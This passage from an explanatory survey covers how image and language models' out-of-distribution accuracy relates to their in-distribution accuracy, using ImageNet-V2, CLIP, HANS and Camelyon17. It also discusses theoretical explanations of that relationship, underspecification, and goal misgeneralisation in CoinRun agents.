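On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied the depth, learning rate and regularisation of their networks, tested them after every pass through the data, and trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. These changes moved models along the line, and all stayed close to it, with an R² of about 0.99. The satellite images gave similar results for average accuracy. A half-trained deep network therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained weaker model with the same ID accuracy. More data from the original source improves OOD accuracy, but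 only by as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicts.

The line did not appear under some shifts, including tissue slides from a new hospital and certain kinds of artificial noise. Where it does appear, it may be because roughly the same pictures are difficult for all the models.

### One prediction, step by step

ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test set. To predict its score on the new one, take the other seven models in the table of ImageNet results, convert their accuracies to the probit scale and fit a line by least squares. The line is

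Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.968 · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.325.

For ResNet-152, Φ⁻¹(0.783) is 0.782. Multiplying by 0.968 and subtracting 0.325 gives 0.432. Φ(0.432) is 0.667, so the predicted accuracy is 66.7%, compared with a measured accuracy of 67.0%.

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) fits a line to a larger set of ImageNet models on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy a with ln(a/(1 − a)). The line has a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896, and it also predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152. The choice between probit and logit makes little difference. In the paper's comparison, R² on ImageNet was 0.984 for plain accuracies, 0.995 for probit and 0.996 for logit.

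The slopes on these scales are below 1, although the slope for plain ImageNet accuracies was 1.11. A constant downward shift on the probit scale lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points near 100% than near 50%, so better models lose fewer points even when the shift is the same. The smaller losses of later models are therefore weaker evidence against overfitting than they seem. The models' nearly unchanged ranking is better evidence. A model that led only because it was tuned to the old images should have fallen behind on the new ones, and almost no models fell behind.

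### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data rises with accuracy on old data, a training method can appear to make models more robust when it has only made them more accurate everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects. They fit a line to standard models and write β(x) for the OOD accuracy it predicts at ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

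ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

which is its height above the line in percentage points of accuracy. ResNet-152, with 67.0% against a prediction of 66.7%, has an effective robustness of 0.3 points.

Effective robustness alone can make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose ResNet-152 answers normally on half the pictures and guesses at random among the thousand classes on the other half. Its accuracy drops to 39.2% on the old test set and 33.6% on the new one. The line predicts 27.8% on the new set for a model that scores 39.2% on the old one, so this model has an effective robustness of 5.8 points. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. In this example, it is −33.4 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

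Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used some technique meant to increase robustness, such as training on deliberately distorted pictures. Most of these techniques gave no effective robustness on new, unmodified photographs, even when they helped against artificial distortions. One test scored each model by its worst result among neighbouring video frames. Models trained to resist small malicious changes were on average 6.7 points above the line in this test, but the same training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

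The main exceptions were models trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5 points. A large training set did not guarantee positive effective robustness, since one network trained on 300 million pictures was 0.23 points below the line.

Accuracy also follows a single line only if no particular model was used to select the new test set. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score barely above chance on these pictures, but above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50.

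### Models well above the line

The largest departures from the line came from models that had never trained on ImageNet's training set. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", one for each class, and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model hasn't trained on the task itself. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task.

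Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested a large CLIP model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. They also tested a model in which each weight is the average of its values before and after fine-tuning.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
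| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and so on) | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

The line from the worked prediction gives an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 64.7% for the zero-shot model, whose measured accuracy is almost 6 points higher. It gives 76.7% for the fine-tuned model, almost exactly the measured value. Fine-tuning still improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whose pictures closely resemble ImageNet's, but reduced it on the other four new test sets. Averaging the two models' weights produced a model that was about 2 points above the line on ImageNet-V2 and more accurate than either original on every test set. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch normally produces a network that does no better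 than guessing.

Andreassen and colleagues tracked effective robustness throughout fine-tuning, using networks pre-trained on other image datasets. It rose to a peak, then shrank even while accuracy was still improving on both old and new data. Networks that started from random weights never had much. Larger and more varied pre-training data gave a higher peak. By the end of fine-tuning, effective robustness had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

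They also have evidence that captions are not essential. A network pre-trained on labelled pictures without captions matched CLIP's effective robustness when they used it zero-shot by mapping its classes to ImageNet's. Forgetting does not explain the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning in any simple way. A network that kept training on its pre-training data during fine-tuning retained 63% accuracy on that data, compared with 39% otherwise, but still lost its effective robustness.

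Pre-training moves some models off the line but not others. Miller and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images were on the same lines as networks trained from scratch, but at higher accuracy. On the camera trap images, the pre-trained networks followed a different line. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning also followed a separate line, on which accuracy on the new pictures was closer to accuracy on the old ones but still lower. This suggests that part of the drop comes from training on the old source and the rest from the new pictures being harder.

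In-distribution accuracy is also a poor guide when choosing how to fine-tune. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates. The two resulting models differed by 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy on shifted data.

### One predictor for two families of models

A single line no longer fits when vision-language models such as CLIP are included. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 vision models trained on ImageNet labels with 39 vision-language models trained with text. Within each family, ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on most new test sets well, but the two families followed separate lines. A CLIP model with 57.9% accuracy on ImageNet scored 39.8% on ObjectNet, while a ResNet-50 with 73.3% on ImageNet scored 31.6%.

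Shi and colleagues propose measuring how bad a model's mistakes are. WordNet, a database of English words, arranges ImageNet's classes in a tree of categories. For each mistake, they find the lowest common ancestor (LCA), the narrowest category that contains both the true and predicted classes. The LCA distance is the information lost in moving from the true class up to that category, averaged over the model's mistakes on ImageNet. Mistaking an ostrich for a lion gives a larger distance than mistaking it for a crane. They reason that a model that recognises ostriches by their long necks will confuse them with other birds, while one that relies on the grass behind them will confuse them with other animals photographed on grass. The second model should do worse on new data because grass is a spurious feature.

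The table gives the R² of each predictor over all 75 models.

| New test set | ImageNet accuracy | LCA distance on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

LCA distance restores a single line for both families on four of the five test sets. But it does much worse on ImageNet-V2, so anyone using it has to know in advance whether the new pictures look much like the old ones. It also predicts OOD accuracy somewhat less well than the pooled figures suggest, because the two families differ so much in OOD accuracy that any measure separating them will have a fairly high R², even if it ranks models poorly within each family.

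Some evidence suggests that the tree of categories matters for more than telling families apart. Shi and colleagues retrained the last layer of several vision models so that confusing nearby categories in the tree was penalised less, then averaged the new layer's weights with those of an ordinary one. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 42.5% on ImageNet-R and barely changed on ImageNet. Most other models gained only one or two points.

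Researchers studying newer models are still looking for measurements that supplement ID accuracy. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares eight models on three benchmarks, scoring how well their reasoning steps match what is visible. When two models were within one point of each other in accuracy, the one with the higher score lost 4–7% less on OOD data. Over 24 results, the correlation between the score and how well accuracy held up was 0.83, but eight models are far too few to establish a line like the one for ImageNet-V2.

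*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) tested whether one property of the attention patterns in vision transformers affects effective robustness. It shifted that property by half the difference between networks trained in two ways, but effective robustness did not shift with it. Neither paper repeats Miller and colleagues' experiment on current models, and most of the evidence for the line comes from models released by 2021.

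### The cost of drawing the line

To fit the line, someone has to collect and label OOD examples and run a range of models on them. They could use the same labels to measure the accuracy of the model they care about directly. The line saves work only for later models, whose OOD accuracy can be predicted from their ID accuracy if their training resembles that of the models used to fit the line. For example, a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models would have underestimated CLIP's OOD accuracy.

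Miller and colleagues suggest that if models' accuracies on old and new data follow a line for one shift, they will probably do so for similar shifts. The most accurate model on the old data is then a sensible choice for the new data, even before anyone labels them. However, this does not predict how accurate the model will be. The three ImageNet test sets that Recht and colleagues built from one pool of pictures each gave a good straight line, yet average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for one and 2.1 points higher for another. Without labels, the line's position has to be estimated from something else, such as how often different models agree on the new pictures.

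## Two explanations of the line

Image classifiers' accuracies on a new test set mostly fall near a line when plotted against their accuracies on the original one, even though the total variation inequality would allow many of the classifiers to change rank. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that classifiers tend to be right about the same images, so a moderate change in the mix of images affects them all similarly. The other is a simple model of the data in which a shift multiplies every classifier's accuracy on the probit scale by roughly the same number.

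### Classifiers that are right about the same pictures

If two classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right where the stronger one was wrong on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of pictures. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, call this share the dominance probability. They measured it for pairs of models, using 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had tested. It was below 9% for every pair, below 5% for 76% of pairs, and lower for pairs further apart in accuracy.

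Their argument is simplest when the dominance probability is zero, so that a stronger model is right on every picture that a weaker one is. They call such models ordered. Take three ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. All three are right on 60% of pictures, only the better two on another 10% (the middle group), and only the best on a further 10% (the top group). Suppose that both groups are 1.2 times as common in the new data. The gap between successive models is then 12 points instead of 10, so the three models lie on a line with slope 1.2. The share of pictures that all three get right can change by any amount without bending the line, because it moves all three accuracies equally.

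The line bends only if the two groups grow by different factors. Write a and b for the sizes of the middle and top groups in the old data, and suppose that the shift multiplies them by 1 + e₁ and 1 + e₂. The middle model's distance from the line through the other two is then

r = ab/(a + b) · |e₁ − e₂|.

If no group shrinks by more than a fraction δ₁ or grows by more than a fraction δ₂, then e₁ and e₂ differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂. Mania and Sra also allow each share to fall by an extra ν₁ or rise by an extra ν₂, so that patterns of success that never occurred in the old data can appear in the new data. Their bound is

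r ≤ (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 · 2ab/(a + b) + max(ν₁, ν₂) + (1 + max(a, b)/(a + b)) · ν₂.

The main term is the average of the two permitted changes multiplied by the harmonic mean of the two accuracy gaps. Moving the line towards the middle model halves the largest distance.

To measure the shift to ImageNet-V2 in this sense, Mania and Sra compared how often each of 274,560 patterns occurred in the old and new test sets, where a pattern records which of three models were right. All the patterns fitted δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. For ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, these values give a bound of 5.5 points, or about 2.7 with the best line. Real models are only approximately ordered, and a numerical search that allowed dominance probabilities of up to 5% gave 8.4 points, or 4.2 with the best line.

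The guarantee is much looser than the measured fit. The 66 models range in accuracy from 21% to 83%, and for ordered models across that range, Mania and Sra's formula allows distances of up to about 10.8 points from a line. No model was more than 4.4 points from a straight line fitted to plain accuracies, or more than 1 point from the line fitted on the probit scale. The argument therefore explains why the models lie roughly on a line, but not why they lie so close to it.

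The supporting data also have gaps. Mania and Sra left out a 67th model, one of three based on Fisher vectors, because some patterns involving it changed much more than the others, even though it was also close to the line. On CIFAR-10, dominance probabilities were below 8%, but some rare patterns became so much more common in the new test set that δ₂ had to be 1.7, which makes the bound almost useless. Mania and Sra reply that the argument can hold despite some violations, since a model's position can be bounded using just two other models, one weaker and one stronger.

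### Why the argument needs both conditions

Mania and Sra give two counterexamples, both starting from accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Models | Shift | New accuracies | Middle model's distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered in both old and new data | Large | 50%, 90%, 90% | 20 points |
| Independent mistakes | Within the limits measured for ImageNet-V2 | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% | 16.3 points |

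In the example with ordered models, the middle group grows from 10% of pictures to 40% and the top group disappears. The middle model then gets right every picture that the best model does, so both score 90%. A line through the weakest and best models predicts only 70% for the middle one.

In the other example, each pattern of success changes only moderately, but weaker models classify many pictures correctly that stronger ones get wrong (the dominance probabilities are 12%, 14% and 18%). Small changes can then add up in favour of one model and against another, and the weakest model overtakes the middle one. If the models had been ordered, the same limits on the shift would have kept the middle model within 5.5 points of the line.

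None of this gives a reason to prefer the probit scale. Mania and Sra found that two line segments fitted to the untransformed accuracies had an R² of 0.997, compared with 0.998 for the probit line. They suggest that the probit line could fit well by luck, because the models lie close to the limits allowed by Mania and Sra's bounds.

### A Gaussian model of the data

A model of the data can explain why the probit scale in particular would give a line. Recht and colleagues earlier proposed a model in which each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, but it is unclear what difficulty corresponds to in real pictures. Miller and colleagues instead start from a distribution of inputs.

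There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The inputs x in class y have d features and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx, the weighted sum of the features, so it is right whenever y·θᵀx is positive. That quantity is also Gaussian, with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

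acc_D(θ) = Φ( θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ) ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides shows that its probit accuracy is simply its signal-to-noise ratio, θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ).

Now let the shift change the mean to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′(θ)) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D(θ)) + (β/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

The line arises because the factor α/γ is the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so θᵀΔ/‖θ‖ is typically only about 1/√d.

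Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 features, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. The last term is then typically about 0.05. A classifier with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy has a probit accuracy of 1, which falls to about 0.7 out of distribution, an accuracy of about 75.8%. A classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to about 91.9%. Nearest-neighbour and random-forest classifiers followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers.

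The derivation requires θ to be independent of Δ, which is true of any classifier trained only on data from D. The derivation fails if someone chooses the shift to hurt a particular classifier. In the simulation's setting, a Δ of length 0.03 pointing directly against one classifier lowers its probit accuracy by an extra 0.47. ImageNet-A is a similar case, since it consists of images that one network misclassified. Independence can also fail when a model has trained on other data that carry information about Δ. When Miller and colleagues added 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution related to the new one, OOD accuracy rose while ID accuracy fell. Training on such data is one way a model such as CLIP could end up above the line.

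Unlike the measured lines, this model's line always passes through zero on the probit scale, so a classifier with 50% accuracy before the shift also has 50% accuracy after it. In the line fitted earlier for ImageNet-V2, the intercept accounted for nearly all of the predicted drop in ResNet-152's accuracy. A change in the signal-to-noise ratio alone therefore does not describe that shift well, although the comparison is loose because ImageNet has a thousand classes and the model has only two.

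### Noise of a different shape

Real inputs do not vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs within a class, which describes how much they vary in each direction, a classifier's probit accuracy is θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ). A shift that multiplies Σ by a constant changes every probit accuracy by the same factor, so the line survives. But suppose the shift adds independent noise with variance s² to every feature. The old probit accuracy divided by the new one is then

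√( 1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ) ),

which depends on the classifier.

For example, suppose one classifier relies on features with a noise variance of 0.005 and another on features with a variance of 0.5, and the shift adds 0.125 to both. The variance becomes 26 times as large for the first classifier but only 1.25 times as large for the second. If their accuracies were 97.7% and 84.1% before the shift, they fall to 65.2% and 81.4%, so the classifier that was more accurate on the old data is less accurate on the new data. In Miller and colleagues' simulation of this kind of shift, the linear classifiers that did well on the new data were those trained with a stronger penalty on the sum of squared weights.

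The same mechanism could explain why one corruption of CIFAR-10, independent noise added to each pixel, did not give a clear line. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary much more in broad patches of light and dark than in fine grain. Independent noise adds the same variance to both, which changes the shape of the covariance.

Miller and colleagues tested this by running the same collection of models on CIFAR-10 test sets with two kinds of noise of similar size. The R² of the line was 0.44 when the noise was independent across pixels and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

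This is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, because the researchers changed little else and the result matched their model's prediction, even for nonlinear networks. It does not show that lines generally come from matching covariance. Artificial fog does not simply rescale the covariance of images, yet it gave an almost perfect line. The model also doesn't explain why each type of corruption gave a straighter line for ImageNet models than for CIFAR-10 models.

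### Families of models that differ in one number

In two further theories, the line arises because a single number determines both errors within a family of models. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies random-features models that predict a number instead of a class. The inputs are Gaussian, and their covariance changes between training and testing while the relation between input and label stays the same. The results are exact in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion.

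Let m be the number of examples and n the number of random features. When n is greater than m and there is no regularisation, n affects the squared error only through t = m/(n − m). The two errors have the form

E_ID = A + Bt and E_OOD = A′ + B′t,

where the constants do not depend on n. Eliminating t leaves a straight line with slope B′/B. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for what Tripuraneni and colleagues call hard shifts, in which the new inputs vary relatively more in directions where the training inputs varied little. For easy shifts, which do the opposite, it is at most 1.

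The relation curves strongly when there are fewer features than examples, but only slightly with a little regularisation. The theorem also concerns squared error and models that differ only in size, so it doesn't explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep networks fall on the same line for accuracy.

This explanation does fit one recent finding about model size. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that tests image classifiers on pictures altered by gradually varying amounts, found that larger models lost less accuracy. But within one family of vision transformers, DeiT3, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for ID accuracy. Larger models therefore did better on the altered pictures because their ID accuracy was higher, not because extra parameters separately made them more robust.

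LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, obtain a similar result for classification errors. They study linear models trained with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In high dimensions, the trained weights behave like aβ + cg, where β is the vector of true weights and g is random noise. Changing the loss function, the amount of data, the label noise or the strength of the penalty changes only a and c. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number changes no predictions, so the error rate depends only on c/a. If the error rate on the old data is R, then tan(πR) = c/a.

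If the new inputs do not vary in any relevant direction that was absent from training, the shift multiplies this ratio by a constant k:

tan(πR′) = k · tan(πR).

With k = 2, an error rate of 5% becomes 9.8% and one of 10% becomes 18.3%. The constant k is above 1 when the new inputs vary relatively little in the directions that matter most for the label. Taking logarithms gives a line with slope 1 and intercept ln k, on a scale close to the probit scale. The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues lacks this intercept.

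The result does not hold for every measure of performance. LeJeune and colleagues show that the logistic and hinge losses, both widely used to train classifiers, can each rank models differently on the old and new data, even when error rates rank them the same way on both. Choosing the model with the lowest ID loss may therefore give worse results on the new data than choosing the one with the highest ID accuracy.

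They also trained several deep networks to tell odd from even digits on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and during training tested them on ARDIS, a harder set. Each architecture followed its own curve, and the theory described every curve well except ResNet-50's. The theory predicts separate curves for networks that have learned different features, so it doesn't explain why many architectures share a single line on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-V2.

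### Checking the assumptions without new labels

Measuring dominance probabilities requires only a labelled test set from the old source. Mania and Sra's limit on the shift is harder to check, because it concerns how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurs in the new data. Measuring that requires labels for the new data, and anyone with enough of them could plot the models' accuracies directly.

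Unlabelled pictures are enough to compare the overall covariance of the old and new inputs. That comparison could give a reason to distrust the line, as it would have for independent pixel noise on CIFAR-10. But it could not show that the line holds, because the Gaussian model also depends on how the class means move and how inputs vary within each class, and measuring either requires labels. Similarly, someone could use unlabelled inputs to decide whether a shift is hard in Tripuraneni and colleagues' sense, but only by assuming that the relation between input and label had not changed.

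A model's training data partly shows whether the model is independent of the shift. Independence is reasonable to assume for models trained only on the old source, but doubtful for a model pre-trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web.

### Is similarity a cause?

Mania and Sra's explanation partly restates the pattern. For ordered models, the distance from the line is zero exactly when the middle and top groups grow by the same factor. Saying that these groups grow by similar factors is therefore close to saying that the models lie near a line, and it does not explain why a real shift would make the groups grow that way.

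Mania and Sra measured the similarity between models on the old data alone, so it is a separate fact. Similarity limits how much a moderate shift can bend the line, as their example with independent mistakes shows, but a line can exist without it. In the Gaussian model, two classifiers that use entirely different features and are each 84.1% accurate make their mistakes independently within each class. Their dominance probability is therefore 0.841 × 0.159, or 13.4%, which is higher than for any pair of the ImageNet models. Both still fall to about 75.8% accuracy under the simulated shift and stay on the line.

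Mania and Sra do not know why real classifiers are so similar, and ask whether the similarity comes from the training data, the types of model or something else. They guess that CLIP is above the line because its mistakes differ from those of earlier models, but they did not measure this. A more direct test would train equally accurate models to make different mistakes and check whether they move off the line. If they stayed on it, the cause would more likely be the shift itself. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their Gaussian model nor the earlier model based on hardness and skill can predict which real shifts will produce a line.

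## Equal test accuracy, unequal accuracy elsewhere

On ImageNet-V2, models trained only on ImageNet have nearly the same out-of-distribution accuracy if their in-distribution accuracy is the same. On some other tests, models with almost identical in-distribution accuracy differ in out-of-distribution accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pre-trained copy of BERT, a Google language model, in 100 separate runs on the same examples. The runs differed only in their random seed, a number used to generate the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

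The examples came from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. "You outwitted me", for example, contradicts "You have never outwitted me". On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made many of the same mistakes. Of 9,815 pairs, every model got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

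A model can do well on MNLI without using much grammar, by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. HANS tests for such word-overlap shortcuts with simple sentence pairs, including some where the shortcuts give the right answer and some where they give the wrong one. The only answers are entailment or not, so guessing gives 50%. Where the shortcuts gave the right answer, every model averaged at least 93%. Where the hypothesis reused words from the premise in a different order and did not follow from it, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. The table shows the five kinds of pair in this group.

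| Premise | Hypothesis (does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
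| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The experiment shows that the seed strongly affected how often a model relied on the shortcut, and that MNLI accuracy barely reflected this. It doesn't show that the right seed makes BERT good at English grammar, since even the best of these scores are mediocre. Passive sentences, in the last row, are an exception to the seed's effect. All 100 models failed on them, so whatever led to the shortcut there did not depend on the seed.

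McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima and that nothing in training favours one over another, so small chance differences determine where training ends. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The models that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and the models that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

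### Tumours at an unseen hospital

Camelyon17 is a collection of microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. In the version Miller and colleagues used, a network classifies small square patches of the slides by whether the centre contains tumour tissue. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, the ID test set has 33,560 more from the same hospitals, and the OOD test set has 85,054 from another hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Half the patches in each set contain a tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

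Models with 95% accuracy at the old hospitals (ID) had accuracies from about 50% to 95% at the new one (OOD), and those near 50% were useless there. The table shows how well a line on the probit scale fitted the results under different kinds of training.

| Training | R², single runs | R², averages over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
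| With altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over ten runs removes most of the effect of the seed, but it did not change the fit for networks trained from scratch. Seeds were the whole explanation for BERT, but here the type of network must matter too. Pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Randomly altering the colours of the training patches, to imitate the differences between hospitals, was the most effective change. It raised average OOD accuracy considerably and reduced its variation, and averaging over runs then removed most of the remaining scatter. But all the networks trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so weaker ones might not have followed the same line.

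It also matters when training stops. When Miller and colleagues used a held-out ID set to decide when to stop each run, R² for the averaged results rose from 0.39 to 0.77. When they used a separate OOD set instead, R² was only 0.46. They don't explain the difference.

Part of the variation may come from the test set. Its 85,054 patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide look alike. If the patches were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put a model's measured accuracy within half a percentage point of its true accuracy at that hospital. With only ten independent examples, the margin would be 43 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between. To test the effect of repetition, Miller and colleagues built test sets of aeroplanes and cats by making many altered copies of a few CIFAR pictures. As they increased the number of distinct originals, R² rose from 0.66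 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set had much less effect.

The ID test set has a related weakness, because its patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. A score of 95% may be partly due to training on other patches from those slides. An early version of the camera-trap data had a similar problem, because its training and ID test sets shared bursts of near-identical photographs. Nearly all fine-tuned models had high ID scores on that version, but their OOD scores varied widely.

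### A coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards for its actions instead of from labelled examples. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left, must avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right.

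In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often missing the coin on the way. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as if it had been trained for a different reward.

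The training reward could not have prevented this. In every training level the coin is at the end, so a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level give the same total for any way of playing. An agent that learns to run right gets a perfect training score, and adding more levels of the same kind would not lower it. The two rewards are like f and g in the spam example.

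The agent might also have learned to head for the wall, because the coin in training was next to one. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the end wall. On all 114 occasions when an agent reached the wall, it kept going right. Each agent also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned to treat the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned to go right.

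The share of coins collected hides much of this failure, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across random seeds. If their only check had been to retrain the agents, the agreement between runs would have been falsely reassuring.

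### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of such cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out ID data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data. If the pipeline selects models only by ID performance, it does not favour one that will work elsewhere, even if such a model is among the candidates. Incidental details, such as the seed, then determine which model it returns.

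They contrast this with structural failure, in which the most accurate model on the training source has to use a spurious feature. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so ignoring them would have lowered ID accuracy. The spam filter's use of "prescription" is similar. On Camelyon17, however, some networks scored 95% at both the old hospitals and the new one, so high ID accuracy did not require poor OOD accuracy. It is harder to tell which kind of failure occurs on the passive sentences in HANS, because none of the 100 models got them right.

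A standard epidemic model shows the problem without any neural network. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. The settings β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But an infected person initially infects βD others, which is 3 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. The first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early simulated data, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

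To detect underspecification, they recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour that an ID test doesn't measure. A stress test can score a model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, or use data from a new source. It can also change one detail of an input, for example by replacing "a doctor" with "a woman" in a sentence, and check how the output changes. They train the same model several times with different seeds, confirm that ID accuracy is nearly constant, and measure how much the stress-test results vary.

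The table gives their results for two image classifiers as mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. ResNet-50 was trained from scratch 50 times. BiT is a larger network, pre-trained once on 300 million pictures and then fine-tuned 30 times.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
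| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

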